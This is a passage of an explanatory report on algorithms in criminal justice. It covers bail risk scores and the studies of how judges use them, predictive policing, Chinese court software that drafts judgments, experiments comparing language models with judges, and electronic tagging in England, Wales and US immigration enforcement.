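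The harm depends on what happens to people with a high score. Chouldechova calculates it for a simple policy in which everyone labelled high-risk gets a harsher penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If judges always followed the label, and high-risk meant 30 days in jail and low-risk meant none, then at the Broward rates black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 6.6 more days in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend.

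### What an algorithm might have done in New York

The best-known argument for giving scores more weight comes from a study of New York City bail decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). The study trained a machine-learning model on cases from 2008 to 2013, using information available to the judge at the bail hearing, and estimated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail.

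Kleinberg and colleagues could not simply compare the algorithm's predictions with what defendants did, because nobody knows whether someone in jail would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the lenient judges' defendants should have resembled the strict judges' defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges had released, simulate jailing those the algorithm rated riskiest until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compare the results.

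According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation showed that crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the number of people in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no change in the crime rate. Crime here mostly means missed court dates. These gains did not require a larger racial gap in jailing, and the model could reduce that gap.

The judges were too ready to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and to jail low-risk people facing a serious one. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting defendants' behaviour. Even this model did better than the judges, presumably because it learned their usual reasoning without their inconsistency from one hearing to the next.

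This was a simulation in which every decision followed the model. In practice, a judge can overrule the model, and the model in use may be a points table like the PSA.

### What judges do with a score in front of them

Dane County in Wisconsin ran the first randomised trial of such a tool in a real court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The clerk numbered cases in the order they came in, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into.

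Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge could release people on a signature, without payment, or demand cash bail. The printout made little overall difference to these decisions, or to how many people missed court or committed new offences. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but the evidence for this comes from small subgroups.

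*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in the same cases, including recommendations the judge never saw. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
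| Tool recommended cash bail, judge required none | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Tool recommended no cash bail, judge required it | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

An override rate can't be interpreted without the hidden column, which shows how often the judge and the tool agreed when the judge couldn't see the recommendation. The judge followed the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was visible, but made the same choice as the tool in 69.9% of the cases where it was hidden, presumably because both count a long record against the defendant. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, so the 75.5% figure alone is not evidence of rubber-stamping. The judge also rejected almost half of the tool's visible recommendations for cash bail.

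Those rejections were not obviously mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that always following them would have been worse, because it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who could safely have gone without it. One reason is that the tool was stricter than the judge. In cases where the judge could not see its recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge required it 25.2% of the time. The New York simulation avoided this problem by holding the jailing rate steady. The two studies are therefore consistent, since a strict points table can do worse than a judge even if a well-trained model does better.

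Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse too. They ran that test in 2024 or earlier, and current models might do better.

Kentucky had used some form of pretrial scoring since the 1970s and made it mandatory statewide in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the change, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months (The Intercept, 2020). Judges then gradually returned to their earlier practices, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but a local researcher also noticed judges overriding the tool.

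Critics of risk scores often make the opposite complaint, that judges will defer to a number because it looks scientific. Kentucky also provides some evidence for this. Albright studied bail decisions there between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations attached to the scores changed but the scores did not. Judges' decisions changed too, and since they had learned nothing new about the defendants, they were responding to the advice itself. A judge who releases someone on an official recommendation has some protection from blame if the person then commits a crime, which may matter more to an elected judge than the prediction does.

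Judges respond to recommendations, but the response is small or fades. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the studies they review, and note that the influence of Virginia's sentencing tool fell over time. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Most of this evidence comes from a few American courts, and a tired judge with more cases might behave differently.

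A bail judge has more information than the clerk who confirms a speeding fine from a photograph. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and so had reasons to disagree with the risk-score printout.

Letting judges override a risk score doesn't guarantee good decisions, since they can add their own bias as well as correct the score's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose case files described aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misbehaviour. In Virginia, judges departed from the tool's advice in favour of some defendants, based partly on age, marriage and employment, but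 black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the advice implied.

### Scores for streets and suspects

Police forecasts of where crime will happen avoid part of the fairness problem because they do not label individuals, though the people who live in a flagged area still meet more police. The program in the best-known trial borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes. A burglary, like an earthquake, makes another one nearby more likely for a while, perhaps because the burglar comes back. For each small square on the map, the expected rate of crime is

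λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum adds a term for each past crime, with tᵢ the time it happened. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime leads to, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Suppose a square normally has 0.05 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately raises the expected rate by 0.02, to 0.07. After a week, about half of that increase has gone. The program ranks the squares every day and sends patrols to those with the highest expected rates.

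Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested a predictive policing program in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, officers received at random a map made by the program or by a crime analyst, and did not know which. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, reports 7.4% less crime per thousand minutes of patrol with the program's maps than with the analysts'. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* gives the effect as 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels.

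The trial counted burglaries and car crime, which victims usually report, so the patrols were unlikely to inflate the figures by finding more offences. But some of the researchers had founded PredPol, the company that sold the software, and independent studies gave weaker results. In a later experiment in Philadelphia with a different program, property crime fell where marked cars patrolled the predicted squares, but there were too few crimes in these small areas to rule out chance.

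The software in these trials replaced the analyst who drew the map. Officers still decided how long to stay in a square and whom to stop there, and they could ignore the map and drive somewhere else.

In 2013 Chicago police went further and scored individuals, piloting a list of the 426 residents whom a program rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police had meant the list for prevention, but commanders had little guidance on how to use it. The researchers suggested that some officers had used it to look for suspects in unsolved shootings. If so, the danger was that officers would use the scores for a purpose the police had not intended, rather than simply obey or ignore them.

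The clearest case of police deferring to a score is in Spain. When a woman reports violence by a partner, an officer answers a series of questions in a system called VioGén, which calculates her risk of further attacks. The result affects how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 reported that officers left the program's result unchanged in about 95% of cases. That rate of agreement is far higher than in Dane County, but there are no comparison cases in which the score was hidden from officers, so nobody knows how often they would have reached the same result alone. An officer who disagrees can also change an answer on the form, and the audit would count that as agreement.

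### Tools withdrawn and tools in use

Several of the American police programs have ended. Chicago stopped using its list in 2019, after later versions had scored nearly 400,000 people. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, a year after the department's inspector general said he could not establish whether it had reduced crime. The company behind PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. In 2020, California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessments.

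Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover programs that support a person's assessment of facts already linked to a crime, so a police force can keep more of its software if an officer makes the assessment. The Spanish and American evidence suggests that this condition could make a large difference or almost none, depending on the officer.

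Britain has been moving towards more use of prediction. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used predictive systems, mostly to forecast where crime would happen. That April, the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official records could help predict who would commit murder. The ministry said the work was only research. In August, the government announced funding for a map, planned for completion in 2030, that would forecast where crimes such as knife attacks were likely. Spain introduced a new version of VioGén in 2025.

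In American courts, risk scores remain common, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that their effect on bail and sentencing has been modest at most. Scores have more effect where a rule attaches a consequence to a risk category. Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release by taking courses, but in general they can use them only if PATTERN rates their risk as minimum or low. This restriction is set by law, so it doesn't depend on whether staff find the score persuasive. A prisoner with a higher rating has to petition the warden for an exception.

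## Software that drafts court judgments and recommends sentences

A risk score gives a judge one number to weigh with everything else in the case. In China, courts and prosecutors use software for much more of the work, including checking evidence, proposing a prison term and writing the judgment. Official policy is that the software only assists. Whether that is true depends on which tasks it performs and how closely the judge checks its output.

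### The tasks in deciding a case

When a man is accused of stealing a motorbike, court staff have to put the police file in order and check whether a witness statement is missing. Someone has to find the law that applies and similar earlier cases. The judge then decides whether the man did it, chooses a sentence if he did, and writes down the reasons.

Much of this work is repetitive. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States, describes judges who spend hours reading files that differ in only a few details and then write almost identical judgments. The table gives the level of automation Chinese courts and prosecutors have reached in each task.

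| Task | What the software does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting evidence | Files documents, transcribes hearings, flags gaps | Automatic for filing; otherwise assisted |
| Finding the law | Suggests statutes and similar cases | Assisted |
| Judging the facts | Points out contradictions | Manual or assisted |
| Choosing a sentence | Proposes a term or a range | Assisted |
| Writing reasons | Drafts the text | Approved |

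Choosing a sentence is relatively easy to automate. For theft, a simple program sets a starting term based on the value of the stolen goods and adjusts it by percentages. With a starting term of 12 months, a 10% increase for an earlier conviction and a 20% reduction for a confession, the program proposes 12 × (1 + 0.10 − 0.20), or 10.8 months. A statistical program finds past cases with similar facts and proposes the usual sentence. Neither program can determine whether the defendant stole the goods or whether the police forced the confession.

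China has experimented with such programs since 1993. Ryan and colleagues report that a district court in Shandong province adopted one in 2006 because its judges' sentences varied widely. In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court launched its own language model, Faxin, which draws on a database of almost 160 million judgments.

*AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) reports that Chinese legal models predicted sentences and calculated criminal damages very well on LawBench, a set of tests from a group led by Nanjing University. They did much worse at citing the right article of law or applying it, so a model can propose the usual prison term without being able to justify it. LawBench dates from 2023 and newer models may do better, but no results for Faxin are public.

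### The Shanghai criminal case system

Shanghai began using the 206 System, developed by the company iFlyTek, in 2019. It combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, checks the evidence, and advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest. It also estimates how dangerous a suspect is, which can affect whether the sentence is suspended. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports that Shanghai expects to use the system in all criminal cases.

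Ryan and colleagues describe the known features of the 206 System as tools for prosecutors, but the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* lists courts among the users of this and similar platforms, which propose sentencing ranges to the courts.

The authorities allowed two academics to study the system from the inside. Using data from 2018 to 2021, they found that it used more than 50 variables to advise on detention and bail. These included the seriousness of the alleged crime and whether the suspect had admitted guilt, but also his occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants only the final recommendation. The defence did not learn what data the system used, how its model worked or how accurate it was.

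A defence lawyer therefore cannot check the result for mistakes the way they could check an American bail score against its points table. If the system counts a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, the lawyer and the defendant may never find out. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so a mistake that the prosecutor misses is unlikely to be corrected at trial.

Shanghai's prosecutors have also trained language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and added DeepSeek in March 2025. A prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official if he wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or if he prefers probation when it recommends prison. In both examples, the extra work falls on the prosecutor who wants to be more lenient. Spain's VioGén is also biased towards caution, but its bias protects a possible victim.

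Formally, the software only assists the decision. But a prosecutor with a full caseload can finish a case at once by agreeing with it, while disagreeing means filling out a form and drawing a superior's attention.

### Drafting judgments in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's courts introduced a drafting system for judges in 2024. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2024) studied how judges there worked with a language model. The judge first decides the outcome, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. Liu and Li expect this order to last however good the technology becomes, because judges remain accountable for the result.

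When a judge decides the outcome and a model then writes the reasons, the judge keeps control over the outcome but loses a check on it. Judges sometimes change their minds while writing, when they find that they cannot make the argument work. A model asked to justify an outcome will usually produce a plausible argument, whether or not the outcome is right. Liu and Li warn that this could reinforce what judges already believe and amplify their errors. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

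The software can also make judges more careful. Fu Luqi, a senior judge in Shenzhen, said in Xinhua's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* that it had flagged inconsistencies between loan agreements and interest rates, which led her to ask more questions at the hearing.

Not every court seems to follow the order Liu and Li describe. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, interviewed Zhao Yating, a judge who had generated more than 70% of a draft judgment with one click after a hearing. She said the style needed work but called the "reasoning and outcome" highly satisfactory. If the software proposed the outcome as well as the reasons, she was approving a decision rather than making one herself and having the software write the reasons for it.

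### How much time a judge has

Xinhua reports that the Shenzhen system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. According to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026), judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before.

Assuming that a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the figures give a rough idea of the time per case.

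| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per judge | 495 | 744 |
| Average time per case | 4 hours 2 minutes | 2 hours 41 minutes |

Time per case fell by about 80 minutes, and faster drafting explains at most an hour of that. The rest may be due to quicker transcription and file review, longer working days, easier cases, or judges giving each case less thought. The unexplained part could be larger, because the system started in June 2024 and many cases end without a full judgment.

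The average of two hours and 41 minutes per case is far more than the few seconds a clerk may spend on a speeding fine, but it has to cover the file, the hearing and the judgment. Judges can also divide their time unevenly. A judge who spends half an hour on each of 372 routine cases still has almost five hours for each of the other 372. People with routine cases are the most likely to get a judgment that nobody has examined closely.

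### The official policy

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) prohibit AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may treat AI results only as a reference, and they may decline to use AI or stop using it at any time. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

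But the same policy directs courts to develop software that warns of deviations in how judges apply the law. A judge can ignore a recommendation, but her superiors may receive a warning that her sentence is unusual. These warnings can expose a corrupt judge, but they can also discourage an honest one from treating an unusual case differently.

According to an official report cited by Sprick, 91% of Chinese courts use sentencing tools and more than 97% use software that suggests similar cases. These figures are for courts, so they don't show how many judges open the tools or follow their recommendations. Sprick thinks judges may welcome a recommendation most in politically sensitive cases, because it lets them feel they share the responsibility. According to the University of Oxford, AI training in China's criminal justice system is neither mandatory nor systematic.

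### Language models compared with judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in a simulated war crimes case. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

| | Affected by precedent | Affected by sympathy |
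|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | Little | Yes |
| Law students | Yes | Little |
| GPT-4o | Strongly | No |

Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it behave more like the judges, but failed. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's or the judges' decisions were better, since that depends on whether a judge should take sympathy into account.

Posner described a second experiment in an April 2026 lecture, in which human judges and AI models decided which state's or country's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Posner was not persuaded that this made the models better judges. He said that law students also apply rules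 rigidly, and asked his audience whether they would want students on the bench.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also reports that people disagree about legal questions far more than models do, even when the models come from different families and receive different prompts. This consistency is an advantage if the shared answer is right, but if it is wrong, every defendant gets the same wrong answer, as people did when Robodebt averaged their pay. When judges disagree, an appeal court can at least compare their decisions.

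Models agree less in political cases. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, with data to 2026) asked 40 models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases and compared their answers with the votes of 16 justices. GPT 5.4 Mini and several other recent models were near the centre. Some small, older models were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson, the most liberal justice on the scale. The models saw only a short description of each case, not the briefs or oral arguments, so the test measures their leanings better than their ability to judge.

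Writing a full judgment is harder than choosing a side. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Members of the examining committee thought GPT-4.1's judgments resembled real ones in format and tone, but were disappointed by the legal reasoning. One judge commented that a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the committee's, which suggests that a second model cannot simply replace a human reviewer.

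GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how those models would perform. But courts may not be able to use the best models. *JUSTICE* (2026), which presents a drafting system for Chinese courts, explains that confidential files have to stay offline, which limits courts to smaller models on their own computers. A flawless result from a leading commercial model may therefore be poor evidence of how well the software in a Chinese courtroom works.

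### Robot judges

The best-known example of a robot judge, in Estonia, never existed. In 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing one to decide claims of up to €7,000, and many articles repeated the story. Estonia's justice ministry denied it in February 2022 in a statement titled "Estonia does not develop AI Judge". The ministry said it had no such project and was only looking for ways to automate procedural steps such as payment orders.

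The Beijing Internet Court introduced one of China's "AI judges" in 2019. It was an on-screen figure that answered questions about procedure and did not decide cases.

Payment orders come closer to automatic justice. In Germany, a creditor can apply for one online, and a court computer can issue it without anyone checking whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects in time, the case can go to a judge. Like speeding fines, payment orders can be handled automatically because most people don't contest them, and they can harm people who never open the letter.

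American judges report little use of AI for decisions. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) describes a survey in which 30% of federal judges had used AI for legal research, but only 1.8% had used it to draft orders or opinions and 1.8% to "make decisions". The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 110 people, so 1.8% would be two judges. Private arbitration may rely on AI more, and sooner, because both sides can agree to its use in advance. The American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform.

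### Why a person still signs

The law is the simplest reason that judges still make the final decision. Legislatures and constitutions give the power to judge to courts made up of people, and a judgment without a judge's authority would be open to challenge. The 2022 Chinese policy also explicitly bans software from deciding cases, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act requires the final decision to remain with a human.

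People who lose a case also have to accept the result, or the state will need bailiffs and police more often. They may find it easier to accept a decision from someone who listened to them. Posner adds that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. In a case that could go either way, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

The signature also determines who is to blame. Zhao Juhua, the president of Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court, says responsibility rests with the judge who makes the ruling. This gives judges a reason to check the draft. It is also convenient for court leaders and software companies, because the judge takes the blame even for software mistakes that he or she had no time to find.

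In two American cases, a judge's signature did not mean that an order had been properly reviewed. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an order at the end of June 2025 that contained serious errors, including quotations that did not exist. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a similarly flawed order in July. Both withdrew their orders after lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and later explained that a member of their staff had used AI and that the order had gone out without the usual review. Both judges had ample authority and legal training. The lawyers found the errors because they had the text, the right to object and, as opponents in the case, a reason to read it closely.

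Defendants in Shanghai have much less chance of doing this, because they see the recommendation but not what produced it. The judge's signature is a real check there only if she reads the evidence herself instead of a summary, has time to do so, and can disagree without damaging her career. A study could test whether judges really check the software's proposal by following the Dane County trial and hiding it from them in a random half of cases. Counting how often judges edit their drafts would not settle this, since a judge can rewrite every sentence without questioning the outcome.

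A judge who normally signs drafts without reading them can still refuse when she recognises a case as political, and the court then has to find someone else to sign. Drafting software makes that easier in one respect, because each judge gets through more work and the court needs fewer of them. At the 2025 rate, Shenzhen could have handled its 2024 caseload with a third fewer judges, so a government that wanted only judges it could rely on would have had fewer posts to fill.

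## Electronic tags, remote supervision and monitored prisons

A judge who does not want to send a defendant to prison can order him to wear an electronic tag, an ankle device that shows whether he is where he has to be. Some people regard tagging as automated custody because the device replaces guards and a locked door. Whether they are right depends on what happens when the wearer leaves the permitted area.

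### From the strap to the arrest

The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026) lists four kinds of device. A curfew tag sends a radio signal to a box in the wearer's home, which registers when the signal stops. A location tag works out its position from GPS satellites and transmits it over the mobile network. An alcohol tag measures the alcohol in the wearer's sweat. Some people on immigration bail carry a device instead of wearing one, and regularly have to use it to prove their identity.

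Tagging starts with manual work. A court or prison fills in an order with the address, curfew hours and any forbidden areas, and a contractor's employee visits the wearer to fit the tag. Detection is then automatic, as software compares the tag's signals with the order and raises an alert if the wearer breaks curfew or enters a forbidden area. Identifying the wearer is easier than identifying a driver caught by a speed camera, because the contractor fitted the tag to a known person.

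Location readings contain errors, especially indoors and near tall buildings. A tag that records its position once a minute takes 1,440 readings a day. If one reading in 10,000 wrongly places the wearer outside the permitted zone, someone who never left home would still trigger a false alert about once a week. The software can wait for several readings outside the zone in a row before sending an alert, but a building that distorts one reading will probably distort the next, and waiting also delays real alerts.

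The remaining steps need people. *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how staff at the contractor Serco must review every alert. If they find a breach, they send officials the evidence in a "breach pack". A police, probation or immigration officer decides what to do, and someone has to go out to make any arrest.

Cutting the strap breaks a circuit inside it and triggers an alert. From then on, the tag shows only where the wearer left it. Officers have to look for him as they would for anyone else, starting with his address and the tag's last position.

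The response is often slow. Under its contract, Serco counts breaches in 24-hour periods that end just before 7am. It must notify officials by 10am that morning and send the breach pack by noon the next day. If a man leaves home at 11pm on Monday, the pack is due at noon on Wednesday, 37 hours later. In February 2026, Serco took 20 hours on average. It must respond faster to breaches by about 100 people whom the authorities consider especially dangerous.

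### How many people wear a tag

The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload* counts 27,496 people with monitoring equipment in England and Wales on 30 September 2026, excluding 102 special cases.

| Group | People | Who responds to a breach | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released from prison | 10,290 | Probation | Return to prison |
| On court bail | 9,060 | Police | Custody until trial |
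| On immigration bail | 4,041 | Home Office | Detention |
| Serving a sentence in the community | 4,003 | Probation | Return to court |

The total was 28,687 in March. Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* attributes the fall between March and June to officials removing expired records, so the fall does not mean courts were using fewer tags.

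The government plans a large expansion of tagging to relieve crowded prisons. Under the Sentencing Act 2026, many prisoners will leave after a third of their sentence and wear a tag until the 40% point. Someone with a 30-month sentence would spend ten months in prison and the next two on a tag. People who would wear one for less than 30 days are exempt, which rules out sentences shorter than about 15 months. In September 2025 the ministry estimated that up to 22,000 more people a year would need tags from 2027. The number wearing one at any time would rise by less, because many would wear it only briefly.

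In the United States, the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, estimated that courts and other criminal justice agencies were monitoring about 150,700 adults electronically in 2021. A chart by Sawyer (2026) that combines criminal justice and immigration monitoring shows steady growth since 2015.

ICE, the immigration agency, had about 184,000 people in its supervision programme in August 2026, according to ICE figures reported in Gazeta News' *ICE monitora quase 54 mil imigrantes com tornozeleiras eletrônicas nos EUA* (2026). More than 127,000 of them reported through a phone app called SmartLINK, and nearly 54,000 wore ankle monitors, up from about 17,000 in early 2025. The programme as a whole peaked at about 375,000 people in late 2022, according to Kocher's *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*.

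The increase in ankle monitors followed a memo of 9 June 2025 in which ICE told staff to use them on everyone in the programme "whenever possible" (*ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The figures deserve some caution. TRAC (2023), a research group that tracks immigration enforcement, caught ICE reporting a rise from 4,576 to 188,934 people on ankle monitors within May 2023. The latest count comes from the GEO Group, which supplies the monitors and profits from their use.

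### Alerts and what follows them

A review for the Ministry of Justice estimated that there were between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year in England and Wales. With about 28,000 people on tags, that is an average of 19 to 107 alerts per person. The National Audit Office gives the review's percentages, which can be used to calculate what happens to every 1,000 alerts.

| Of 1,000 alerts | Number |
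|---|---|
| Caused by software errors | 30 to 100 |
| Lead to a breach pack | 100 to 500 |
| Lead to a breach pack with a recorded outcome | 20 to 135 |

Nearly half the recorded outcomes are "no further action". Many wearers in these cases really were a few minutes late, so most of the alerts are not false in the way that a wrong face match is. Where no outcome is recorded, officials may still have acted on the breach. The government doesn't know how many breaches lead to enforcement.

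Reviewing even 3 million alerts, at three minutes each, would take only about 75 full-time staff. Acting on breaches takes far more work, and the probation service was about 2,200 staff short in March 2026. Police also told the auditors that courts often send people home on the same conditions after they breach bail, though the auditors could not verify how often.

Some people who should be wearing a tag don't have one. In 2025, Serco fitted a tag within the standard two visits for only 45% of adults, partly because people were out or refused. The rate was 62% in early 2026. In March 2026, about 8,900 people, or 24% of those with an active order, had no tag on record. Some of these orders had already ended, and officials were still checking how many. The figure excluded people whose tag had been disconnected for two weeks or more, though the official caseload still counted them as tagged.

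The prison and probation service plans to automate part of the response with a system that would message wearers almost immediately after a breach so that they could correct it themselves. This would suit someone who has lost track of time, but not someone who has cut the strap. Work on the prototype was on hold until June 2026.

### Tagging compared with prison and with release

Whether tags reduce reoffending depends on what would have happened to the wearer otherwise. The best-known studies compare tagging with prison, but they can't just compare the two groups' reoffending rates, because judges tend to give tags to the people they trust most.

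The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky avoided this problem in Argentina. Cases in the province of Buenos Aires reached judges more or less by chance, and some judges used tags much more than others. Suppose lenient judges tag 20 in every 100 defendants and strict judges tag five, and two fewer of the lenient judges' 100 defendants reoffend. If the judge affects reoffending only through tagging, that difference must come from the 15 defendants who got a tag only because of who heard their case. Tagging then reduced reoffending among those 15 by 2 ÷ 15, or about 13 percentage points.

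Jenny Williams and Don Weatherburn used the same method for non-violent offenders in New South Wales. In France, Anaïs Henneguelle, Benjamin Monnery and Annie Kensey used the fact that courts introduced tagging at different times.

| Place | Tagging compared with | Difference in reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Prison | 11 to 16 points lower |
| France | Prison | 6 to 7 points lower after five years |
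| New South Wales | Prison | 16 points lower after two years |
| England and Wales, suspended sentences | The same sentence without a curfew tag | About 8 points lower after one year |
| England and Wales, community orders | The same sentence without a curfew tag | About 11 points lower after one year |

The first three studies are good evidence for replacing some prison sentences with tags, but they don't show that the tag itself prevents crime. People can lose their jobs and homes when they go to prison, and they meet other criminals there, so those who were tagged might have done equally well without a tag. In France, the benefit was greatest for people who had to work and received home visits from officers, which suggests that something besides the tag helped.

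The English and Welsh figures, published in 2025, come closer to measuring what the tag adds, but they are less certain because judges may have chosen people for tagging based on differences the researchers could not measure. A second evaluation, which used court reconvictions, found smaller differences. The evidence is also stronger for the time people spend on the tag than for the time after it is removed. An interim evaluation of people released from prison with an alcohol tag found no statistically significant effect on returns to prison.

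Location tags can also connect a person to new crimes. In 19 police areas, software compares the movements of tagged burglars and thieves with the places where crimes happened. The National Audit Office reports that reoffending was about seven percentage points lower for some of these crimes, and that police made an estimated 16,000 fewer arrests because they could rule out suspects who had been elsewhere.

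### Reporting by phone, kiosk and score

The SmartLINK app replaces some visits to an immigration office. Users photograph their face, and the app checks the photograph with face recognition and records the phone's location. According to TRAC's *Immigration Detention Primer*, more than three million people on ICE's docket are not in detention, and many outside the supervision programme may have to check in only about once a year.

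An ankle monitor costs ICE just over $2 a day and the SmartLINK app about 96 cents, so the 37,000 ankle monitors added since early 2025 cost about $14 million a year more than the app would have. About 98% of people in the programme attend their court hearings, according to The Straits Times' *Asylum seekers in US sue over ICE requiring more tracking devices*. Most of them use the app, so ankle monitors could do very little to improve attendance. They may help more when ICE wants to find and deport someone who has lost their case. In Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*, the Department of Homeland Security defends them as more accurate than the app.

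Some people now wear a monitor in addition to paying bond. Talking Points Memo's *What It’s Really Like to Live With an ICE-Issued Ankle Monitor* describes a woman it calls Linda, who was released from a jail in Hawaii after a charity paid her $10,000 bond. Officers made her wear a monitor anyway. It gave her electric shocks, and she had to seek help with faults four times in four months. One of the migrants suing ICE over the policy says she lost her cleaning job because customers did not want to see the device. For people like them, who would otherwise have been free, the monitor adds a penalty instead of replacing detention.

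Software can also help decide how closely to supervise someone. ICE has used a program called Hurricane Score to advise officers on supervision. It scores people from 1 to 5 on how likely they are to abscond. Probation services have used risk scores mainly to reduce contact with people unlikely to reoffend. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia that began in 2007, about 1,500 low-risk people either stayed on ordinary probation or had to visit the office only about twice a year. Roughly the same share of each group faced new charges within a year.

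New York City let many low-risk people report at a kiosk, where they verified their identity and entered whether they had moved or been arrested. This gave officers more time for people with higher risk scores. Such systems automate routine contact, but an officer still has to follow up when someone misses an appointment.

### Cameras and robots in prisons

In prisons, software can monitor people who are already confined. Ryan and colleagues report that systems in Chinese prisons monitor prisoners' facial expressions, emotions and movements and send the data to a central control room. Jiangsu province announced in 2024 that it was buying two drone patrol stations for Pukou Prison. As with city brains, officials and suppliers may be exaggerating what the equipment does.

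Tracking movement is the more plausible part. A camera can detect that a prisoner has climbed a fence or fallen to the floor, and a guard can check at once. Emotions are much harder to read. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research in 2019 and found that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are concentrating, for example. Software that treated scowls as anger would therefore miss most angry prisoners and flag some who were only thinking. Prisoners would also have reason to learn to keep a blank face.

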